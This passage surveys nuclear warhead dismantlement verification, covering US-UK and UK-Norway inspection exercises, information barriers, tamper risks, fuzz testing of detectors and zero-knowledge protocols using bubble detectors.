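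In the 2013 campaign the team measured plutonium in three drums, separately and together, and the masses came out 30 per cent too high. The error was the same at every distance, so the team could scale the results down, which gave an average of 106 grams of plutonium-240 against a true figure of 105. It could do this only because it knew the true figure. Later analysis traced most of the error to the detector model, which used a detection rate of about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons when the real rate was probably nearer 0.7.

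An error of this size could change the verdict. Kerr and colleagues give an example threshold of 25 grams of plutonium-240, which corresponds to about 500 grams of weapons-grade plutonium. Without the correction, an object with only 20 grams of plutonium-240 would have measured 26 grams and passed. The barrier was also unfinished. It kept the mass off the screen, but the detector data stayed in a file on the computer, and the team had put off deciding how either side could check the equipment.

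Errors in measuring mass matter most when an inspector wants to know whether all the plutonium that entered the dismantlement room left it in the right container. According to Anderson and colleagues, gamma measurements give a lower limit on the mass and neutron measurements an upper one. Both limits shift as technicians take the warhead apart, because the material's shape and shielding change. The Atomic Weapons Establishment had not solved this problem by the time of their 2012 review. Suppose the readings show that a warhead holds between 3 and 5 kilograms of plutonium and that the container leaving the room holds between 2.5 and 4.5. Those readings would be consistent with nothing missing, but also with the host having kept a kilogram.

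### Inside the weapons plants

Alongside the measurements, the two countries held four exercises to test whether foreign inspectors could work in a weapons plant. The hosts practised "managed access", letting visitors into a sensitive building while controlling where they went and what they saw.

American visitors toured Burghfield, the British plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, in May 2002. The National Nuclear Security Administration reports that minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. The British let specially briefed staff answer questions in their own words, and no secrets got out, despite some probing questions.

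When the Americans hosted at the Pantex plant in February 2006, they prepared scripted answers. The British visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real plant workers, though they became more confident as they learned more. Scripts reduce the risk of accidental leaks but can make honest hosts look evasive.

The Pantex visitors were planning how to verify the removal of 200 plutonium cores from one type of weapon. The hosts accepted their proposals for seals and equipment checks "in principle". The exercise also showed that the hosts could not have given the same access without revealing classified information. That was not a problem between Britain and the United States, but it would be in a treaty with almost any other country.

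The teams went back to Burghfield for two weeks in September 2008 to follow two declared warheads, one based on uranium and one on plutonium, through an imaginary dismantlement agreement. They had no working information barrier, so a Livermore physicist did its job by hand. A physicist can notice an odd reading better than a machine can, but both sides have to trust the physicist completely. In this case an American handled data at a British weapons plant, which rivals would be most unlikely to allow. The teams only pretended to take several of the other measurements.

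The last exercise was the most realistic. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, describe how the United States played a fictional country called Tachonia and Britain played another called Avalonia. The two sides spent about eighteen months negotiating, first over equipment and then over the procedures for using it. In November 2011 the Tachonian inspectors came to Burghfield to monitor the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. The warhead was a detailed mock-up with real fissile material and imitation explosives.

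To stop anyone from removing or swapping fissile material unnoticed, the teams built a "room within a room" around the work, with cameras, seals, panels that would show tampering, and radiation detectors at the exits. The Livermore neutron barrier was first used there and successfully measured an item unknown to its users.

### Who may check the equipment

Before inspectors can rely on a barrier, they must authenticate it, which means confirming that it reports accurately and that nobody has altered it. During the 2010 to 2011 exercise, the two sides found that they had different ideas about who should take part in authentication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes Hauck and Russell's account of the disagreement. In that account, the inspectors had not expected to justify their checks or explain why they accepted or rejected equipment.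 The hosts had expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled check could lead to a false finding that they had broken the treaty.

The hosts asked for reasons, but the inspectors found this "intrusive and controlling" and refused to give any. The hosts then became less sure that the inspectors were sincere about cooperating.

Both sides had a sensible case. An inspector who explains every check lets a dishonest host prepare for them. A host with no part in the checks has little defence if the inspector makes a mistake or invents a fault. The disagreement arose between close allies after ten years of joint work, when no real weapons depended on the result.

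The exercise also revealed a conflict between authentication and the host's need to be sure that equipment is safe and leaks nothing. In response, the two countries began jointly designing a radiation monitor for doorways in 2013, so that neither would be handed the other's finished product.

### Torland and Luvania

Norway has no nuclear weapons and no equivalent of the 1958 agreement, so Britain could not share warhead secrets with it. The two countries nevertheless began joint research in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two countries, describes this as the first time that a state with nuclear weapons and one without had tried to collaborate on such research. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, took part as an independent observer.

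Britain and Norway avoided giving away secrets by swapping roles and holding the first exercises in Norway. Norway played Torland, which had ten remaining nuclear bombs of a type called Odin. Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons, which Torland invited to verify the dismantlement of one Odin. The Norwegian hosts had no real weapon secrets to reveal, and both teams got to see the problem from the other side.

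The mock-up bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope, in place of plutonium. A detector can recognise cobalt-60 easily because its gamma rays have two main energies, which are strong and far apart. Testing the grade of plutonium requires measuring the ratio of two isotopes from much more complicated spectra, which the partners did later. They therefore overstate what cobalt could test when they argue, in Reistad, Burjan and colleagues' *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009), that it allowed them to tackle all the relevant technical problems without any risk of proliferation.

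The UK and Norway designed the information barrier together, and each country built a copy. They assumed from the start that neither would trust a device it had not helped design, that complicated equipment would be hard to check, and that the results of a check would be hard to explain to politicians. They therefore kept the barrier simple. A germanium detector sent its readings to a battery-powered box of standard electronic parts. The box showed a green light if it found enough of the declared material and a red one if it didn't, and then deleted the data. Inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for another and examine the one taken out. Even after a measurement, they could inspect every module except the one that had processed the data.

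The Luvanians first visited in December 2008 to see the site and negotiate, and returned in June 2009 to follow the dismantlement over several days. They had to give up their phones and watches, and the hosts supplied numbered notepads and read the notes afterwards. Host staff operated all the equipment while the inspectors watched. NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) shows the stages the inspectors were not allowed to see, including removing the bomb from its transport container and opening the hatch over its core.

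The inspectors relied heavily on seals. They swept the dismantlement area for radiation, then put seals on the inside of the building and on the containers. They made each seal unique with a dab of glue mixed with glitter. Because a host would find the random pattern very hard to copy, a photograph of it could show whether anybody had replaced the seal. Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts in the room and could have made measurements without supervision.

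The teams used the barrier four times, and each time it showed green.

### A less helpful host

In December 2010 the countries took their real roles, with Britain as Torland and Norway as Luvania, at a low-security building on an Atomic Weapons Establishment site. The planners told the British team to put security first and to do nothing for the inspectors unless asked. According to *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative: Further Research into Managed Access*, the Norwegians asked for building plans, the dimensions of the weapon container and details of its construction. The British team refused all three requests because the layout and the container were part of the site's security.

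Only four inspectors at a time could enter Torland, for no more than 75 minutes. The Norwegians thought this meant 75 minutes with the container, but the British included the time spent changing into protective clothing. The Norwegians also picked seals at random, took one set away to test and left another for use, which was a good precaution against doctored seals. But at times neither team could see the set for use on its way to the container, so either side could have switched it.

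The Norwegians left without a full picture of the building and could not identify routes by which Torland might remove material. They also did not know how the container was made, so they could not judge how it might affect a radiation measurement. They could not work out a suitable inspection plan.

The 2010 exercise changed the players, the site and the security rules as well as the hosts' attitude, so it is unclear from the exercises whether friendly hosts make inspections more successful. It also lasted only two days, because the planners wanted to explore the effects of security and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. The strongest lesson is that the parties should settle definitions and procedures long before the inspectors arrive.

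### From cobalt to plutonium

After 2010 the partners adapted the barrier to plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes tests in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams with a range of isotope ratios. The partners then improved the calculation and tried it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. The improved calculation checks that plutonium is present and that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. The software came in two versions that do the same mathematics, because the partners wanted to know which would be easier to check. One was in Ada, a language fairly close to ordinary notation, and the other was in assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions.

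The algorithm fits curves to peaks in the gamma spectrum and calculates the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 from their sizes. To do this, it has to subtract the background of other radiation beneath the peaks. For illustration, suppose that a plutonium-240 peak has 1,000 counts on top of a background of 2,000. If the algorithm underestimates the background by 5 per cent, it adds 100 counts to the peak, an error of 10 per cent. A sample with a true ratio of 0.095 would then read about 0.105 and fail a limit of 0.1.

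Norwegian scientists later looked for such weaknesses. *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of running the algorithm on gamma data collected during the barrier's development. The team found a few discrepancies in how the algorithm fits peaks and judged that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also studied how a cheat might use other radioactive sources to spoil the result.

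*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of the method on used reactor fuel, which contains plutonium and many other radioactive substances. The isotope ratios agreed well with those from PC-FRAM, an existing program for measuring isotopes, although other substances caused some discrepancies. Used fuel is a severe test because of its high background radiation. The results suggest that the method is basically sound, but that a host who could add radioactive material to the container might be able to disturb the measurement. Norway and the United Kingdom call their barrier a research tool and say that using it in a real inspection would be difficult.

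### Trust and confidence

During the 2009 exercise, relations between the teams grew friendlier. At the end, both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, despite what Norway and the United Kingdom call "obvious weaknesses" in the verification methods and in the hosts' security. The organisers began to question the value of that confidence.

Starting in 2013, they set up exercises for students with King's College London, partly to study this question. The researchers defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation about the other side's motives. A state may trust its partner but have no means of catching it cheating, or distrust its partner but be sure of catching any cheating. Verification has to work in the second situation. The inspectors in the 2009 exercise had praised Torland's cooperation as exemplary, so some of the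 confidence they reported may have been trust.

The study was designed to separate the two by controlling both the technical information students received and the human side of the exercise, and observing how each affected their assessment. The students came from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Six exercises had taken place by April 2015, when the analysis was still in progress, and Reistad later reported a total of eight in *Disarmament Verification*. Even a clear result would need some caution, because students do not have to report their verdict to a government.

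### What a state without nuclear weapons could verify

The British players, in the role of Luvania, could track an object through the exercise. They checked the room before and after the work, monitored everyone and everything that went in or out except the sealed containers, and tested the declared container with the information barrier at each stage. They reported high confidence that the objects Torland called the Odin weapon had gone through the declared process. Norway and the United Kingdom call this part of the work the chain of custody. It required no knowledge of how to build a bomb, and they concluded that a state without nuclear weapons should be able to contribute to it.

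The Luvanians could not verify that the object was an Odin, or even a nuclear weapon. A few of them had seen the outer casing, and the hosts had shown them records with serial numbers, dates and signatures, but a cheating state could produce all of these. The partners call this the initialisation problem. The later plutonium barrier did not solve it because it did not test mass, and it could not do so unless the host declared something about the mass of plutonium in its weapons. Torland might have passed with a casing that contained a few hundred grams of weapons-grade plutonium and kept the real weapon.

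An inspecting state with its own nuclear weapons would still face the problem, although its experts would have a better idea of what to look for. At a workshop in London in December 2011, delegates from twelve states without nuclear weapons and from the United States suggested that inspectors should follow a weapon through more of its life, instead of first seeing it when it reaches the dismantlement plant. The weapon's history would then be some evidence that it was real, as it is for a golden warhead taken from a deployed missile. But Torland would also have had to let the inspectors into its military bases.

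## How host and inspector can trust the same instrument

The disagreement between the American and British teams in 2010 and 2011 came from a problem that affects every information barrier. The host and the inspector must both trust the same instrument, but the way either one checks it can undermine the other's check.

The inspector authenticates the instrument, checking that it gives accurate results and that nobody has altered it. The host certifies it, a process that the National Nuclear Security Administration defines as assuring the host that the equipment meets its safety and security rules and will not reveal secrets.

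The inspector mainly fears a trapdoor, a hidden condition such as a switch, a radio signal or a time of day that makes the instrument pass a fake warhead. Princeton Engineering (2019) quotes Alexander Glaser on a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room: "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light". The host fears a hidden channel that leaks secrets, such as a memory chip that stores the spectrum or a light that flickers in code.

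### The last person to touch the box

Under New START, the inspecting state supplied simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. The inspectors sent their equipment 30 days ahead, the host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it while an inspector watched, and the host stored it between uses. Inspectors then checked that the counter still responded to a test source, but did little or nothing to check its software.

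A barrier that measures warheads needs stricter checks, and the order of those checks matters. Whichever party examines the barrier last can tamper with it, the host by adding a trapdoor or the inspector by adding a hidden channel. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, say that both parties will typically want the final access. The inspector may also want to open the barrier after the measurement, when it might still hold traces of the warhead's spectrum. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that after thirty years of research no system had satisfied both parties at once.

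Designers worked first on the host's problem, protecting secrets. Karpius and Williams (1999), in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, complained that most earlier systems had treated authentication as an afterthought. The detector that Padilla, Valencia and colleagues (2020) describe in *Prototype for Unclassified Radioisotope Algorithm* protects secrets well because it stores only a running tally, never a spectrum, but their project still left out design for authentication and protection against tampering.

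### Choosing at random between identical units

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way to give both sides the assurance of a final inspection. The host certifies several identical units. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and others to take home and disassemble. The host knows every unit is safe, and the inspector knows the host could not predict which ones would be taken apart.

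Suppose the host has tampered with k of n units and the inspector takes m of them home. The chance that at least one of those m is a doctored unit is

P = 1 − C(n−k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten units, two of them doctored, and three taken home, the first is clean with probability 8/10, the next with probability 7/9 and the last with probability 6/8. Multiplied together these give 47 per cent, so the inspector has a 53 per cent chance of catching the host.

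The host gains only if the inspector also chooses a doctored unit for the measurement. The last column of the table gives the chance that the inspector does this and that the three units taken home are all clean.

| Doctored units out of 10 | Inspector catches at least one | Host cheats and gets away with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

The host's best choice is to doctor two of the ten, which succeeds about one time in eight and gets the host caught more than half the time. If it did this with a new batch of ten at each of three inspections, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of never being caught.

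These figures assume that the inspector's laboratory always recognises a doctored unit. If the trapdoor is too well hidden to find, the host can put it in all ten units, and random selection won't help. The small supply of units is another constraint. Sandia Lab News reports that the American team made fewer than 24 sets of detectors for New START. If one set in a stock of 24 were doctored, an inspector would have to take home 12 to have an even chance of finding it.

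The host must also guard the units from certification until measurement, and the inspector must guard the chosen ones from the moment of selection, inside a building the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that people often invoke random selection without understanding its practical details well.

### Buying blind and building together

Another precaution is to buy ordinary parts without telling the seller what they are for. A manufacturer that doesn't know a part will go into a warhead detector has no reason to plant anything in it. But this protection lasts only until one side is alone with the part. Brotz argues in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that the provider of equipment is whoever last had sole control of it. Off-the-shelf equipment that the host buys and has waiting for the inspectors therefore counts as provided by the host.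 Commercial electronics may also contain the manufacturer's secret software, which neither side can read.

The parties can instead design the instrument together. According to *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a report on programmable chips by Sandia and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, one party usually begins with more confidence in the equipment and the other has to catch up. Joint design should remove that head start. MacArthur and colleagues add that the two sides mostly want the same things from a design, including simplicity, separate modules, full documentation and no part that either side cannot understand.

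The US-UK doorway monitor, begun in 2013, is an attempt to build an instrument that both host and inspector can trust. It is meant to detect small quantities of fissile material leaving a room, and the partners planned to try it in a weapons plant to practise certifying and authenticating it. The National Nuclear Security Administration's report on the joint work from 2000 to 2015 gives the plans but no results. A doorway monitor is a fairly easy case. Jennings, Alcorn and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced Portal Monitoring for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, note that past research used detectors that only count radiation. These are easier to certify, but they cannot identify isotopes with much confidence.

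After the parties agree on a joint design, the inspector still has to confirm that the box in the room matches it. Brotz suggests checking at every stage of development, comparing the circuit diagram with the agreed requirements, then the list of connections with the diagram, then the board layout with that list. Each output that passes becomes the reference for the next check. Once the parties trust a finished piece of software, they can compare later copies with it bit by bit. The earlier comparisons are harder because the inspector must determine whether two different descriptions specify the same functions and no others. Brotz says these comparisons are likely to leave some doubt, and that in many cases the tools for them do not yet exist.

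### Open designs and closed chips

Publishing the design lets outsiders look for faults. Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser argue in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2016) that research teams should share one intensively tested set of hardware and software instead of each developing its own. An earlier barrier from the Princeton group used a small commercial board with open software, but the board's circuit and processor were proprietary.

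Even if an instrument's design is completely published, an inspector can't fully verify its chip. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that nobody can yet completely inspect digital hardware with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. An inspector can therefore read the program without knowing what the processor does with it.

Software has a similar gap. Vavrek and colleagues wrote an attack that left the measurement program unchanged but replaced two functions in a widely used library that the program called. An inspector who compared the program with the agreed copy would have found no difference.

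### Seals and enclosures

A tamper-indicating enclosure is a case that shows whether anyone has opened it. For the 2011 exercise, the United States worked on cases with optical fibres in the walls, and Britain worked on a sealed surveillance camera. These enclosures matter most for an instrument that has already measured a warhead, because the inspector may never be allowed to look inside it again.

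Their weakness is that the host keeps the box in its own building, with no inspector present, and has a state's resources. Vavrek and colleagues assume that such a host can defeat most seals, locks and passwords undetected. Johnston and Warner give more direct evidence in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*. They worked on a team at Argonne National Laboratory that looked for ways to defeat security devices, and they had studied many hundreds of seals. They found that the seals typically had serious design flaws and were easy to spoof, and that the people who inspected them almost always lacked the training to spot tampering. They say better seals are possible but would take time and money.

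### Testing with known sources

Inspectors can also measure a source whose contents they know and check whether the instrument gives the right answer, as the Americans did at Sarov. This catches a broken instrument but may miss a trapdoor that is inactive during the test.

Vavrek and colleagues tried to make such tests harder to evade by using fuzzing, which feeds a system random inputs. Before handing over a detector, the inspector measures a source under a long, secret list of random settings. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the measurements and compares the readings. The team tested this on a sodium iodide detector with a trapdoor that duplicated 10 per cent of the gamma rays between two and three in the afternoon, so that a host could remove a tenth of a weapon's fissile material unnoticed. The random settings included the time on the computer's clock. None of 100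 repeated measurements raised an alarm on the untampered detector, compared with 38 on the tampered one.

A more sophisticated trapdoor would open only when the instrument detected plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The team concedes that fuzzing would not have found one, because the test source was caesium-137. Testing with plutonium would help, but the host would be guarding the plutonium. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to imagine how an inspector could put a trusted plutonium standard into the instrument without the host knowing which standard it was.

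Fuzzing also needs detailed readings to compare, which an information barrier is designed to withhold. Suppose the AVNG had a trapdoor that worked only in secure mode and added 10 per cent to the mass. The four Sarov sources would measure 1,093, 3,825, 1,099 and 2,207 grams instead of 994, 3,477, 999 and 2,006. Each would still fall on the same side of the two-kilogram limit, so the lights would not change. Only a source between about 1,820 and 2,000 grams would reveal the trapdoor.

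### A computer from the 1980s

To avoid relying on a chip that nobody can inspect, Kütt and Glaser run their barrier on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s, when nobody planned to use it on warheads, so nobody had a reason to build in a trapdoor for that purpose. It also has too few transistors to hide much (4,237, against billions in a modern processor), and hobbyists have photographed it and reconstructed its entire circuit.

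The team built two cards for the computer, one to power a sodium iodide detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. Thorium welding rods around the detector emit gamma rays at 2,614 keV, which set the energy scale. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes at the rate expected from a warhead a metre away, and sorts them into twelve energy bands. It then compares them with a template using a chi-square (χ²) like the one in TRIS, except that it allows only for the randomness of radioactive decay and adds up the bands without averaging them. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a person to read through.

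For the test, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added stood in for the fake. The team measured each 150 times and set the limit for χ² at 100, an arbitrary figure that real parties would have to negotiate. The results for the two were clearly separate. The spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern instrument, because the crystal, not the computer, limits the sharpness of the peaks.

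The test shows that an old computer can do the calculations. It is weaker evidence that the computer can detect fakes, because a cheating host would be more likely to remove some plutonium than to add an isotope with its own conspicuous peak. The processor's age is also no evidence that the two new cards can be trusted, and a host could put a modern chip inside an old casing. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for such a swap with X-ray microscopy, comparing each chip with the known circuit, or by confirming the chip's age. That check is feasible for a chip with 4,237 transistors, but it would not be for the modern chips an AI model needs to run.

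### Security theater

Johnston and Warner doubt that such remedies will be enough. They use "security theater" to mean measures that look protective but would not stop a serious adversary. They say an information barrier must work reliably, keep secrets in, and produce results that inspectors can believe even if the host builds and operates it. They expect engineers to solve the first two problems but think the third may have no solution. They also think researchers have concentrated on software, encryption and hidden switches, although other lines of attack are more likely.

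Johnston and Warner back this up with a list of 25 warning signs, including developers who desperately want the device to work, heavy reliance on software checks, and the absence of anyone whose job is to break it. By their count, barriers show 17 of the signs and seals show 16, while the rule that two people must be present around nuclear material shows six. The scores are the weakest part of the argument, because they rest on the authors' own judgement and several signs, such as great pride in the technology, would fit almost any new invention. Johnston and Warner also do not describe an attack on an actual barrier. Their advice is sound and does not depend on the scores. They recommend bringing in hostile testers early and often, and not letting a device's developers decide whether to adopt it.

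The usual answer is that the inspector does not need certainty. MacArthur and colleagues accept that the host must have total confidence in certification while the inspector needs only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They think this imbalance is offset because most treaties are reciprocal, so each side acts as both host and inspector, and because either side can veto a design. Vavrek and colleagues likewise aim to make cheating too difficult or expensive, rather than impossible.

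This is a good answer where the inspector can estimate the odds, as with the ten units, because a 53 per cent chance of exposure may well deter a state. Nobody can estimate the odds of exposing a trapdoor buried in a modern chip. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both parties are committed to the agreement, whereas Johnston and Warner worry about the case where one is not.

Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, calculate how much an inspector learns from a barrier, measured in bits. One bit settles a question that was fifty-fifty. In their simulated example, a genuine item contains caesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which. The barrier shows "valid" if the count of gamma rays falls within a certain range. With a wide range, the verdict could reveal nearly 0.8 bits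 about the second isotope. For example, an inspector who already knew that the container held either a genuine cobalt item or a fake yttrium one could tell from the verdict which isotope was inside. A narrower range revealed very little about the isotope and still told the inspector a reasonable amount about whether the item was genuine. The two sides can use the calculation to negotiate the range, but it assumes that the barrier does only what its designers intended.

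## Zero-knowledge protocols that never record the secret

In every barrier described so far, a detector records the warhead's radiation and the rest of the equipment hides the recording. The host worries that the recording will leak, and the inspector can't see what the hidden electronics do with it. In 2012 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research proposed a measurement that never contains the secret, so an inspector could look at all the data. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

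### Two bags of marbles

An ordinary proof usually shows why a statement is true. The easy way to prove that 221 is not prime is to point out that it equals 13 times 17, which reveals the factors. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace zero-knowledge proofs, which do not reveal why a statement is true, to the cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

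Alice has two small bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into each bucket. Bob chooses nine of the pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts again. If he finds 4,350 marbles in each, the bags were equal. But he can't tell whether the bags held 137 each and the buckets 4,213, or 90 and 4,260.

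Suppose Alice is cheating, and one bag holds 137 marbles and the other 90. She could prepare one mismatched pair of buckets, with 4,213 marbles in one and 4,260 in the other, and hope that Bob leaves it until last. Her chance of succeeding is one in ten. If they run the procedure three times, it falls to one in a thousand.

Cryptographers require that an honest Alice pass such a procedure (completeness), that a dishonest one almost always fail (soundness), and that Bob learn only the result (zero knowledge). In *ZKPs*, Kassaras and Maglaras (2020) explain that a procedure is zero-knowledge if someone who does not know the secret could forge a record that looks just like a real one. Alice and Bob's procedure meets this test because Bob could have written "4,350 and 4,350" without ever meeting Alice.

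For the same reason, Bob's record will not convince anyone else. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) count this as a drawback for arms control, because two governments will want to show third parties that they have not colluded. Their panel of specialists from Sandia and Los Alamos met in 2014 to look for weaknesses in the zero-knowledge protocol for warheads.

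### Preloading the detectors

The 2012 proposal relied on a hypothetical detector that kept only three binary digits of each count. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), published in *Nature*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston used an existing type that has no electronics. A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of superheated liquid, which is hotter than its boiling point but has not boiled. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet turns into a visible bubble of vapour. The bubbles stay in place, so a tube that receives two doses of neutrons shows the sum of both.

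The inspection sends a beam of neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV) through the warhead to an array of these tubes. Fewer neutrons get through where the warhead is dense or thick, so the bubble counts would form an X-ray-like picture of its interior. To avoid this, the host exposes each tube in advance, giving it as many bubbles as the warhead will later prevent from forming. Each tube starts with N − T bubbles, where N is the public count with nothing in the beam and T is the secret count through a genuine warhead.

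Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describe the steps, which in simplified form are:

1. The two sides bring a reference warhead and the item for testing to the inspection site in sealed containers, and agree on N.
2. The inspector chooses how to turn the containers and where to place the tubes.
3. The host privately prepares two sets of tubes with the right preload for each position, and covers them so that nobody can see the bubbles.
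4. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the tested item.
5. Both items receive the same dose of neutrons.
6. The two sides uncover the tubes and count. If the items match, every tube has about N bubbles.

The 2014 simulations used a target of N = 5,000 bubbles per tube. If part of the warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 1,200 bubbles, the host preloads the tube behind it with 3,800, and a genuine item brings the total to 5,000. Where the warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 3,000 bubbles, the host preloads 2,000, and the total is again 5,000. The inspector sees the same uniform image that an empty beam would give.

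In practice the counts vary, because neutrons arrive at random. They follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for independent random events, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The preload has a mean of N − T and the measurement a mean of T. The chance that the total is exactly k comes from adding up every way of splitting k into j preloaded bubbles and k − j new ones:

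P(k) = Σ [e^−(N−T) (N−T)^j / j!] × [e^−T T^(k−j) / (k−j)!] = e^−N N^k / k!

The sum runs from j = 0 to k. The exponentials multiply to give e^−N, and the binomial theorem reduces the rest to N^k / k!. The result is a Poisson distribution with mean N, which does not depend on T.

The host's preload must have this random noise too. If the host put exactly 3,800 bubbles in the tube every time, the total would still average 5,000, but only the 1,200 new bubbles would vary, so the standard deviation would be 35 instead of 71. An inspector who repeated the measurement a hundred times could estimate T from the scatter to within about 170.

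If the host has altered the item so that only 1,000 bubbles' worth of neutrons get through, the total averages 4,800, which is 200 bubbles, or 2.8 standard deviations, too low. A genuine item would leave a given tube that low about once in 430 tries, so an array of several hundred tubes could easily contain one, and the inspector has to judge the tubes together. If ten tubes were each short by 200, the combined shortfall would be about nine standard deviations.

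Glaser and colleagues tried this in simulation on the British Test Object, an unclassified set of nested shells that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. They replaced its tungsten rings with lead ones and set N at only 1,000. With a rule that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine items, 60 to 65 tubes were enough to catch more than 99 per cent of the fakes. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) also shows that when N is 5,000, the picture reveals whether 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total, have been removed.

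### Why a cheating host has to guess

The host prepares the preloads in private and could make one to suit a fake. A fake with T = 1,000 needs a preload of 4,000 to reach 5,000. But the inspector decides which set of tubes goes with which item. If the 4,000 set goes behind the fake and the 3,800 set behind the reference warhead, both pictures are flat and the fake passes. If the inspector swaps the sets, the fake gives 4,800 and the reference 5,200. The host has to guess the inspector's choice, so each round halves the fake's chance of passing.

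Preparing two identical sets doesn't help the host. With 3,800 in both, the reference passes but the fake is always exposed, and with 4,000 in both, the reference is always exposed. With 3,900 in both, the totals would be 4,900 for the fake and 5,100 for the reference. Each differs from the expected 5,000 by only 100, which could go unnoticed in a single tube but would amount to 4.5 standard deviations over ten similar tubes.

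An inspection may also cover several items at once. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider n items, one of which is the reference, and let β be the chance that a mismatched preload goes unnoticed. If the host presents s fakes with s matching preloads, the inspector's random assignment pairs them all correctly with a probability of one in C(n, s), the number of ways to choose s things from n. That is smallest when about half the items are fakes. With five fakes among ten items, it is one in 252. The host does better by faking every item except the reference, which gives a chance of passing of at most

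1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

For ten items and a β of 0.1, this is 19 per cent. A second round with fresh preloads would reduce it to under 4 per cent. For a single tested item, it is 55 per cent after one round and 5 per cent after five.

The panel at Sandia thought this late choice by the inspector was one of the most valuable parts of the proposal, and that it could work with other kinds of detector. It gives the inspector an active role even though the host still owns the equipment. But it takes time. According to Marleau and colleagues, each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and more than a few tens of measurements per item would probably be impractical.

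### Steel and aluminium cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Instead of a warhead, they used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood. They placed seven bubble detectors in a row behind it, about 110 centimetres from the neutron source, and exposed them for about four minutes at a time. Bubbles hide one another in photographs, so the team limited each exposure to about 120 bubbles and added up the counts from ten exposures, which gave an N of 1,191.

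The experiment measured an arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones. The table gives a chi-square for each. With seven tubes, the chi-square for a matching item would average about seven.

| Item under the hood | Chi-square | Chance that a matching item would do as badly |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453 | less than 1 in 10^16 |
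| One steel cube added | 133 | less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | about 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method easily exposed three of the fakes. Whether it caught the aluminium one depends on the rule for rejection, since an inspector who rejected only results with a probability below 1 per cent would have passed it. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter test or repeated measurements in such cases. Doubling the number of bubbles would roughly double the excess over seven, which would be enough to identify the fake.

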